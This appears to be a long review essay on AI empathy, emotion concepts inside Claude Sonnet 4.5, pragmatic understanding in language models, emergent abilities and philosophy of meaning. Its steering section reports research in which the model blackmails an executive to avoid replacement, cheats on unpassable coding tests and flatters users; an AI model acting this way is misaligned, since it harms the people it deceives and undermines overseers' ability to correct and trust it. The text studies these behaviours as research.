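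In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 6,282 people across nine studies AI-written replies about their own emotional situations, labelling some as human and some as AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they were labelled as human. This advantage shrank if participants suspected that a person had used AI to help. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

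An AI had written every reply, so better writing can't explain the difference. People were responding to the belief that somebody cared about them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe an earlier experiment that varied the author and the label separately. Recipients gave higher ratings to replies that an AI had written, and also to replies labeled as human. People might therefore respond best to a reply that an AI wrote but that they believe came from a person.

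In their first study, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Participants then took a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were accurate. They chose the human deck more often, but rated the replies more highly when they chose the AI deck. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

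Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, offers a better explanation than mere prejudice for why people devalue empathy from AI. She argues that we value empathy partly because it helps us predict how someone will treat us later, and that it is credible because it takes effort. A friend who spends an evening writing to you will probably also answer the phone next week, whereas ELIZA's expressions of sympathy took no effort. Effort can't be the whole explanation, however, because Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones.

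Arguably, the recipient's belief shouldn't decide whether empathy is valuable. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy is valuable to her child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. But the child can also rely on the parent to keep caring for him, while McCarthy's robot comforted Travis well and would have abandoned him as soon as its calculation changed. A chatbot's "I'm here with you" may be just what a frightened person needs to read, but he would be unwise to rely on it for practical help, such as getting to the hospital.

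## Do the emotion concepts inside a model work as emotions do?

A chatbot that writes "I'm here with you" may only be producing a phrase that often follows bad news, or something inside it may connect the user's situation with a concept of fear or grief. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report finding such concepts in the company's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that strengthening or weakening them changes what the model does. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour like that of a person influenced by an emotion, driven by an internal concept of that emotion. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

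Researchers had some reason to expect models to represent emotions. An angry customer and a satisfied one write different letters, so pretraining should favour a network that tracks which one is writing.

### Finding a vector for fear

The researchers wanted one direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion. They found these emotion vectors as follows:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
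2. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories about a character with each emotion. There were 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and 12 stories for each topic and emotion, or 205,200 in all. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
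4. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which it varied, enough to account for half of the variation. They removed these directions from every emotion vector.

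Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (7, 1) over the stories about fear and (4, 3) over all the stories. Step 4 would then give (3, −2) as the vector for "afraid". The real lists are far longer. To measure fear in a new passage, the researchers calculated how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of this vector. To steer the model towards fear, they added the vector to its activity, much as Li and colleagues did with metaphor.

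### Situations or words?

The researchers tested the vectors on twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user's daughter has just taken her first steps. In another, a user out of work for 18 months has received an eviction notice. The vector for the intended emotion was generally active just before the model began its reply. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to answer sympathetically.

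Leaving out the emotion word gives less protection than it seems to, because the other words in a story can still hint at the emotion. One of the study's stories, for "desperate", is about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, and many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much can be inferred from such words alone. He used static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For each story, he averaged the vectors of all the words, ignoring their order.

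Anthropic hasn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that a different model had written from the same instructions. His averages matched 41 to 51 per cent of the stories he held back for testing to the right emotion, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. A method that can't represent who did what to whom can therefore sort these stories fairly well.

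A better test changes the situation but keeps the words almost the same. In one such test, a user writes that he feels great because he has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared a safe dose of 1,000 milligrams with a life-threatening dose of 8,000. They saw no clear difference between the two messages in the model's early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose became more dangerous.

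The user says he feels great whichever dose he has taken, so the vector is responding to a danger he hasn't noticed. This is closer to what the student's friend did when she heard about his exam. Barenholtz accepts that these messages can't be tested with averaged word vectors. He thinks the messages and the steering experiments are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

### Steering preferences and misconduct

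A vector can be active without affecting anything the model does, so Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They used its choices to give each activity a score, calculated like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

The more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about an activity, the higher that activity tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The team then added a vector while the model read half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. In chess, a player rated 212 points above an opponent could expect to score about 77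 per cent against him.

This shows that the vectors affect the model's choices, but it is less clear that they work like moods. A blissful mood would probably make a person look more kindly on everything she was offered, but the researchers added the vector only to the words for particular activities, which may have been like adding a flattering adjective.

Steering also changed how often the model blackmailed someone in a simulated company. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles the company's email. It reads that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The team used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone. They steered with one vector at a time, at a strength of 5 per cent of the usual size of the model's activity.

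| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so these effects don't come from just any disturbance of that size or from unpleasant emotions in general. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Steering slightly towards anger also increased blackmail, but when the steering was strong, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

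The "desperate" vector was also linked to blackmail without steering, which might push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. The team ran six versions of the scenario fifty times each, and the versions that led to more blackmail generally had more "desperate" activity before the model started writing.

In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the best honest method. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by checking a few of them and applying a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when strongly steered towards it.

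When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered towards "desperate" on the adding task, it cheated every time, but the example they print shows no sign of desperation. The vector evidently does more than make the model use emotional words, and anyone monitoring only the text would have missed its influence.

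Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more inclined to flatter users, while steering it away from these concepts made it harsher. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness to see whether its prediction came true. When steered towards "loving", the model praised the paintings as a gift.

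### Whose emotion is it?

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair private. It became active again when the model, as Alex, considered what to do. The same vector was active for both characters, so its activity alone doesn't show which of them is supposed to be desperate.

Sofroniew and colleagues studied this further with dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or to Claude, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced nearly the same vectors. People have a special relation to their own fear that they don't have to a stranger's. The researchers found no sign of such a relation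 in the model, but they don't rule it out.

The vectors also don't last the way a mood does. Someone who gets terrible news at breakfast is still sad when she reads a cheerful advertisement at lunch. The model's vectors mostly represent the emotion that matters for the next few words, so when Claude writes a story, they track the characters' emotions. This fits the comparison of a chatbot to an improvising performer.

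To look for more lasting representations of emotion, the researchers trained a program to recognise a speaker's emotion from the model's activity, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The program did well on dialogues like those it was trained on. But the ordinary documents that activated it most contained little emotion, so the researchers concluded that it may have learned quirks of its training examples.

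A language model may not need a persistent emotional state. A mechanism called attention lets it use information from earlier tokens at any point, so it could call up the same emotion again for each new sentence. From the outside, this might look just like a lasting mood.

### What post-training changed

To see where the emotion concepts came from, the team applied the same vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. The patterns of active emotions just before a reply had a correlation of 0.83 between the two models on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult messages. The researchers conclude that the model largely acquired its emotion concepts in pretraining, from text that people had written for other purposes.

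Post-training made the "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" vectors more active, and the "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" vectors less active. The changes were similar for neutral and difficult messages, with a correlation of 0.90.

The replies also changed. One user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listened. The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern. The finished model expressed concern immediately and called the isolation a warning sign. The finished model's reply is probably better, although the user might have disagreed.

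Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against flattery and hostility may have produced this more subdued character. If so, the model could have become gloomier without anyone intending it. However, they assumed that each vector meant the same thing before and after post-training, and didn't check this by extracting new vectors from the base model.

### Repeating the study elsewhere

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) did extract vectors from a base model, though a different one. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download. He then compared how the vectors were arranged.

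In both models, similar emotions had similar vectors. Claude's vectors differed most in a direction that corresponded roughly to valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and next most in one that corresponded roughly to arousal (how intense it is). These are the two main dimensions in many psychological theories of emotion. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings of 45 emotion words. The last column shows Hollowell's results from Gemma's fixed vectors for the words of the stories, before any layer had processed them.

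| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, base | Gemma's word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, which was a clear second dimension only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included. His result supports the view that post-training isn't needed for this arrangement. But much of the arrangement was already present in the word vectors, so it is weak evidence that a model understands emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say the arrangement isn't particularly surprising.

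Hollowell also found that the vectors are rather crude. In ordinary documents, 90 of the 171 activated most strongly on a number, a space, a punctuation mark or a word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Still, most of the passages that strongly activated a vector suited its emotion, even when the single highest token didn't.

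*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tried steering, which he did not, and reports consistent changes in the behaviour of models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. But in models this small, Anthropic's method of subtracting the average did not arrange the emotions by valence.

Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the blackmail experiment on the same model, because the company doesn't publish Claude's parameters. According to Hollowell, it hasn't released its code either. Anthropic was studying its own product and could benefit from making Claude seem psychologically rich or from showing how carefully it looks for misconduct. The results may still be right, but the steering figures in particular depend on Anthropic's own reporting.

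### Two things that emotions do

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, accept the results but think "functional emotions" is the wrong name for them. They ask whether Claude's emotion vectors do what emotions do, rather than objecting that Claude has no body or feelings. They name two functions of emotion.

An emotion helps someone interpret a situation. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each appraises it. Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude does something similar when it detects the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think one stable vector for fear is a poor match for human fear. Studies have not found a consistent pattern of brain activity for each emotion, and the activity varies between people and occasions. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that a stable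 vector is more like the learned meaning of the word "fear".

An emotion also reorganises how someone responds. When a person becomes afraid, her attention narrows to the threat, she decides faster, she remembers frightening details better and she is more ready to run. These changes last for a while and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of fear, not consequences of it. They say nothing like this happens in Claude, which carries out the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token. A vector for desperation changes the output, but so does any other information in the conversation.

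They would be persuaded by evidence that an emotion-like state causes lasting changes in several parts of a model's processing, including its attention, speed, and the kind and likelihood of its responses. The model wouldn't need neurons. They compare the model to a frightened crowd, which has no single body but can still fix its attention on a threat and decide more quickly.

### Do the steering results answer them?

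The argument from stable vectors is the weaker half of the objection. The researchers got a single vector for fear by averaging 1,200 stories, and an average can't show how much the individual cases differ. An average over many frightened people would hide their differences too. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of brains. It may be equally hard to infer what a model must be like from the variability of brains.

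Claude also interprets the same words differently depending on context. In another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user is planning a big anniversary party and says that the marriage has been going either really well or really badly. The sentence about the party is the same in both versions, but the "happy" concept was more active in the model's later layers when the marriage was going well.

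Steering suggests that the vectors are more than word meanings. In the adding task, steering with "desperate" produced calm prose and a dishonest program. If the vector only made related words more likely, we would expect the prose to sound desperate. Steering instead changed the kind of response and its likelihood, which is one of the things Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

But a rich enough concept of desperation could have the same effect. A novelist who decides her hero is desperate will have him lie and take risks, perhaps without ever writing the word, and she needn't be desperate herself. Claude may likewise use the concept to work out what Alex would do next. Steering shows that the concept influences Claude's behavior, but not whether it functions like the hero's emotion or only like the novelist's idea of it. The difference may not matter much for predicting whether Claude will blackmail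 someone.

Goldenberg and Gross are too confident that the model's processing never changes. The sequence of calculations is fixed, but how strongly each token draws on earlier ones varies, and steering might affect this. A model that reasons in writing can also take more or fewer steps before it decides. The experiments described here mostly measured what the model chose and wrote, so they can't show whether its attention narrowed or it decided sooner.

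The psychologists have the better case on persistence. During the coding task, "desperate" activity rose with each failure and fell once the cheating program passed. That looks a little like an emotion building and then subsiding, but the activity may simply have followed text that was becoming more desperate. The steered runs aren't evidence of persistence either, because the researchers kept the concept active themselves.

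A fairer experiment would give the model a frightening story and then an unrelated task, such as summarising a long report that mentions one small hazard. If the model had something like fear, it should give the hazard too much space, and this effect should fade as the conversation continues. Removing the "afraid" vector during the summary should eliminate the effect. The researchers would also have to check that the model wasn't just continuing in the style of the story.

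### Calm without character

Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a model could pass that test and still lack something that matters when we decide whom to trust. The argument comes from Aristotle, who thought virtue was a settled disposition to feel and act well. Someone who resists the temptation to steal does the right thing, but an honest person has been formed so that her feelings and reason agree.

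When steered towards "calm", Claude never blackmailed Kyle. It would be odd to call this self-control, since the researchers could produce the opposite result by changing a plus sign to a minus. Zare accepts that Claude has functional emotions in a limited sense, and thinks that three further conditions would turn such emotions into character:

- **Stakes of its own.** Something must matter to whether the system can keep working, as a battery's charge does for a robot. A sentence about a flat battery can be ignored, but a flat battery can't.
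- **Continuity over time.** The system's past must change how it evaluates new events. A model can write a warm thank-you note, but it generally doesn't go on feeling that it owes somebody a favour.
- **A model of itself.** It must connect its history with lasting values, which a new set of instructions can't simply replace.

Zare's conditions seem too strict in places. A man with severe amnesia can remain recognisably kind, although he no longer adds to his history. Zare could answer that the man became kind before he lost his memory. But a language model also acquires its dispositions before anyone talks to it, and Zare grants that training changes them substantially. It is more useful to ask what those dispositions are and how stable they are.

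Being easy to manipulate doesn't prove that someone has no character. Enough alcohol can make a gentle person violent, but we usually judge her by how she behaves when sober. Zare proposes a similar test for machines. An experimenter would push a system's internal activity away from its usual state for some time, stop, and see whether it recovers without a reminder of how to behave. She would compare it with a system that behaves equally well in ordinary tests, but only because it was instructed to. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not distinguish character from compliance.

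Another of Zare's tests could use an episode Anthropic recorded. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. An experimenter could give one model a token limit that really cuts it off and another a limit that exists only in its instructions. If only the real limit changed how the model planned its work, that would be some evidence that the model had a stake in the outcome. Zare warns that such a stake wouldn't make a model good, since a selfish or deceitful character can be just as stable as a virtuous one.

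## What does human guidance add to what a model learns from text?

Claude seems to have learned its emotion concepts mostly in pretraining, and post-training then adjusted how active they were. Guidance may work similarly for pragmatics, bringing out an ability to take hints that the model already learned from text, or it may create an ability that text alone doesn't provide. Researchers have studied this by comparing models before and after post-training, training them further on implied meaning, and changing only the prompt.

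### "I wore gloves"

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, made one of the first such comparisons. They used 600 exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly, as in "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." They made two versions of each exchange, one ending "which means yes" and the other "which means no", and counted the model as right if it gave the correct version a higher probability. GPT-4 had to write its answer because the researchers had no access to its probabilities. Some prompts also included solved examples.

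The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.

| Model | Training after pretraining | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 58 | 66 | 69 |
| Cohere-52B | None | 59 | 63 | 65 |
| BlenderBot | Dialogues | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 61 | 57 | 62 |
| Cohere-command-52B | A new instruction for each example | 60 | 73 | 75 |
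| GPT-4 | A new instruction for each example | 82 | 82 | 82 |

The two Cohere models make the best comparison because Cohere-command is the Cohere base model with instruction training added. Ruis and colleagues conclude that training on varied instructions is important for pragmatic understanding.

Yet Cohere-command was hardly better than its base model until it saw a solved example. Ruis and colleagues thought a single example was unlikely to teach a model about implicature, so they tried examples with random answers, and the scores didn't fall. The examples had apparently shown the model what kind of answer to give rather than how to interpret implicature. A low score may therefore mean only that a model hasn't understood the task. This could be true of base models too, although the Cohere base model was still ten points behind after five examples.

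Cohere and OpenAI hadn't disclosed exactly how they trained these models. If the training instructions included questions about indirect answers, post-training may have taught the models this skill directly. Ruis and colleagues admit they can't be certain what caused the improvement.

### Newer base models

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, gave the same test, without solved examples, to newer base models. OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5 per cent. Qwen3-4B scored 69.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for GPT-3, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. Pretraining alone can therefore bring a model's score well above chance, though Ruis and colleagues had not found this in the models of 2022.

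There are two reasons for caution. The test questions had been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. The web also now contains many conversations with chatbots, so a recent base model may have learned some post-trained behavior from them.

Yu and colleagues also tested models with openly documented training at each stage of that training. They showed each model two replies to the same remark and asked why a speaker might choose one over the other. For instance, a man asked whether he is going to the gym might say that he has been slacking off lately, or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of 10 by comparing it with one that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and fully trained models generally scored 8 or more.

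Some of that improvement may be in style. Post-training teaches a model to write like a chatbot, and GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, is itself a chatbot and may favour that style. Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but they may like the same style. More training didn't always help. After learning from example answers, OLMo-2-32B lost to its base model in 57 per cent of comparisons, and it pulled ahead only after further training on preferences.

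### Teaching the reasons

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to interpret indirect answers. Suppose Ami asks John whether he can make a cake, and he replies, "Can birds fly?" Some models learned only from the label, "yes", while others also learned from a written explanation, such as that birds obviously can fly, so John means that he can obviously make a cake. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels, and it wrote the explanations.

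Explanations raised scores by an average of 11.12 percentage points compared with labels alone, but the gains varied widely. The table shows the results when the models learned by copying correct answers. The scores are out of 100 and weight "yes" and "no" equally.

| Model | Before training | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57 | 45 | 82 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 71 | 71 | 78 |
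| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 82 | 93 |

Llama did worse after training on labels than with no training, so part of its gain from explanations came from avoiding that damage. Sravanthi and colleagues also tried a method that trains a model to prefer right answers to wrong ones. With this method, explanations raised Llama's score by 14 points and Qwen's by 1, but lowered Gemma's by 4. Without Llama's result in the table, the average gain across the other five comparisons is about 6 points.

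They then tested Gemma on skills it hadn't practised. One was presupposition, or what a sentence takes for granted, as "He has stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke. Another was reference, or what words such as "there" stand for. Gemma scored 44 on presupposition after training with explanations and 19 after training with labels. The scores for reference were 69 and 4, respectively.

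The score of 4 is suspiciously low, since Gemma scored 16 before this training. After so much practice at answering "yes" or "no", it may have been giving the wrong kind of answer. Still, 69 is far better than 16, even though nobody had trained Gemma on reference. Gemma improved little on metaphor. Its score on Fig-QA, the collection with the clothes that smell like a crowded gym, was 62 before training and 64 after learning from explanations.

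Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PragReST*, tried this recipe on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and found that it helped only on Ruis and colleagues' test. The training data had included an expanded version of that test. Park and colleagues' own method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model to write the explanations. With Qwen3-14B it worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 6,000 questions about implied meaning, with answers, and the researchers kept the half that it rated most highly.
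2. It answered these questions under an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else.
3. The researchers trained it on the answers that it judged correct, but left out the instruction, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted.
4. They then rewarded it for new answers that it judged correct.

Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82.7 to 86.5 per cent on Ruis and colleagues' test and from 81.7 to 85.8 on the collection that includes Nate's garbage. Both new scores are within a point of the human average. The researchers had supplied a few examples and a way of reasoning, but hardly any facts about what people mean, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Without the instruction to compare alternatives, the same procedure produced a little over half the gain. However, the model had already been through ordinary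 post-training, so this experiment can't show how much came from pretraining.

### Grice in the prompt

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) added a summary of a linguistic theory to the prompt instead of training a model. One summary covered Grice's theory, and the other covered relevance theory, according to which hearers look for an interpretation worth the effort of working it out. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage of correct answers on 520 questions, 125 of them about irony.

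| Instruction in the prompt | All questions | Irony |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 84.2 | 69 |
| Think step by step | 87.7 | 86 |
| Follow Grice's theory, without a summary | 90.2 | 90 |
| Follow Grice's theory, with a summary | 94.0 | 92 |
| Follow relevance theory, with a summary | 93.5 | 92 |

The summaries brought GPT-4o up to human accuracy on irony, but most of the improvement came from letting it reason before answering. Its accuracy on metaphor rose from 90 per cent with step-by-step reasoning to 96 with Grice's theory and 98 with relevance theory.

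Sato and colleagues tested whether any impressive theory would help GPT-4o. When told to follow graph theory, a branch of mathematics, it scored 84.0 per cent over all the questions, which was worse than with step-by-step reasoning. They also invented a theory called Distance-Primacy Pragmatics, in which anything said within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command. Describing this theory didn't help, but GPT-4o scored 90.0 per cent when the prompt merely named it, almost the same as when the prompt named Grice's. Perhaps the word "pragmatic" was enough to make GPT-4o look beyond the literal meaning.

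The summary of Grice's theory may also work partly in this way, since under that theory a speaker who seems to break a maxim must mean something else. Sato and colleagues chose the kinds of question that involve non-literal meaning, so a model that became more likely to read any remark as non-literal would probably have scored higher too. This is a risk because a similar method improved Mistral's reading of ironic remarks but made it misread sincere ones.

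GPT-4o had the same parameters under every prompt, so the improvement can't have come from further training. The summary doesn't mention quarrelling children or fathers in cars, so GPT-4o must already have known enough about both to see that a father who calls the back seat pleasant is being ironic. The prompt could have supplied a method for using that knowledge, but naming the theory also helped, so GPT-4o probably knew some of the method too.

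This supports the view that guidance can bring out an ability that is already present. It doesn't show that the ability came from pretraining, because GPT-4o has also been post-trained. Someone would have to try the same prompts on its base model to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. A failure is also hard to interpret, because another prompt might have worked. For example, under all the main prompts, GPT-4o missed the irony of the teacher who called a weak pupil "really sharp".

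### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some researchers have argued that scale can produce new abilities without any guidance. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, but the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better. If a model came to understand irony this way, its makers might have done nothing to cause it except make the model bigger.

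In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump can come from the scoring rule. Suppose a test accepts a ten-word answer only if every word is right. If each word is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Chance that each word is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
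|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As the model's accuracy per word rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its score rises by only 11 points. From 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises by another 49. A researcher who looked only at the score, without giving credit for each correct word, would mistake steady progress for a sudden new ability. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found such steady progress in addition problems, where larger models got progressively more digits right.

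Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, and had found that small models were giving correct answers a higher probability while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a pass mark can make a small change look like a jump on these tests too. If a model raises its probability for the correct one of two options from 0.49 to 0.51, its answer goes from wrong to right even though the model has hardly changed.

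Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's pretraining penalty had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition, each from a different random starting point, fell into two groups even on a continuous score, as if each had either learned the method or not. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

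*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that we often care about the all-or-nothing result, so the smoother score isn't always the one that matters. If someone answers an invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow," a friend who understands everything except that the speaker isn't coming has failed to understand the reply.

Scores on tests of implied meaning show little sign of a sudden jump as models get larger. On Ruis and colleagues' test, four instruction-trained OpenAI models scored 57, 65, 69 and 72 per cent in order of size. In Yu and colleagues' study, the scores of Qwen3 base models rose from 64 to 67 and then 70 per cent as the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Even a real jump would mainly show that the models' makers had failed to predict it.

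### Which of these abilities were beyond the design?

Nobody wrote any of these models' skills as rules, so all of the skills go beyond the design in the weakest sense. Companies that sell chatbots want them to understand what users imply, so none of the skills goes beyond the design in the sense of being unwanted.

Yu and colleagues' base models are the best candidates for having learned a skill that nobody set as a training target, since pretraining rewards only predicting text. Sravanthi and colleagues and Park and colleagues trained models on implied meaning, so better scores on it don't show an untargeted skill. Gemma's progress on reference does, at least as far as their training is concerned. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 and Cohere-command were trained for these skills without seeing the instructions and feedback that the companies used.

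It is harder to tell whether the models succeeded on new cases. Park and colleagues' model was trained on questions it had generated itself, but the tests came from public collections that may have been in its pretraining data. Sato and colleagues' results have the same problem, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data.

OLMo 2 is the most promising model for settling this question because its training text is public, like Pythia's. Researchers could remove the test questions and any explanations of similar remarks from that text, then retrain the model with and without post-training. This would be expensive, and removing every explanation would be hard because novelists often explain what their characters mean.

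## Does it matter whether a competence was learned or built in?

Retraining OLMo 2 might show researchers where its skill with hints came from. Some philosophers think a system's history also determines whether its words mean anything. Lentz told Richard that all the meanings in Helen's answers were Richard's. On this view, we can't say whether Lentz was right without knowing how Helen came to give those answers.

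### Borrowed meaning

A reading of 39 on a thermometer means that the patient has a fever only because people drew the scale and use the instrument to take temperatures. Philosophers call this derived meaning. The doctor's belief that the patient has a fever seems to have original meaning, which doesn't depend on an interpreter, because it would be about the patient even if nobody else ever learned of it.

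The mercury's connection with heat doesn't depend on us, since it expands whether or not anyone is looking. But nothing about such a connection can count as a mistake. Fred Dretske (1932–2013), an American philosopher, gave the example of a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. We call this a false alarm because we installed the bell to signal visitors. Without that purpose, the ring would be an accurate sign of a short circuit.

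A person's thoughts can be wrong even though nobody installed them, and a theory of original meaning has to explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor presented in 1984. If dogs and blows to the head both make someone think "dog", we need to explain why the thought doesn't mean "dog or blow to the head".

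### A thermostat and a sniffer dog

Dretske argued in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) that computers manipulate symbols, but that what the symbols mean makes no difference to what the computers do. Something can have a meaning and an effect without the meaning causing the effect. His example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The glass would still have broken if she had been singing about something else.

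The book explains how learning can make meaning matter:

1. A state inside a system indicates some condition in the world, which means that the state occurs when the condition holds and normally not otherwise.
2. At first, the state has no particular influence on what the system does.
3. Learning gives the state control over some behaviour, and does so because the state indicates that condition.
4. Indicating the condition is now the state's job. The state is wrong if it occurs without the condition, and what it means helps to explain the system's behaviour.

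A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the furnace. The bend indicates the temperature, but it controls the furnace because an engineer connected it, based on what she believed about the metals. If she had been wrong and the strip responded only to humidity, she would still have connected it the same way, so her belief explains the connection, whatever the strip actually indicates.

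Now suppose a police handler trains a dog to sit when she smells marijuana. At the start, the smell produces a certain pattern of activity in her brain, but this pattern doesn't make her sit. The handler rewards her for sitting beside bags that contain the drug. The pattern occurs at those bags and not at others, so the rewards strengthen its connection with sitting. The connection therefore exists because the pattern indicated marijuana. If the pattern had been a response to floor polish, the rewards would not have strengthened the connection, whatever the handler believed about dogs' brains.

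Dretske calls the smell the triggering cause of the dog's sitting. The structuring cause is whatever gave the smell that effect. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the program are the structuring causes. For the dog, the structuring cause includes what her brain activity indicated during training.

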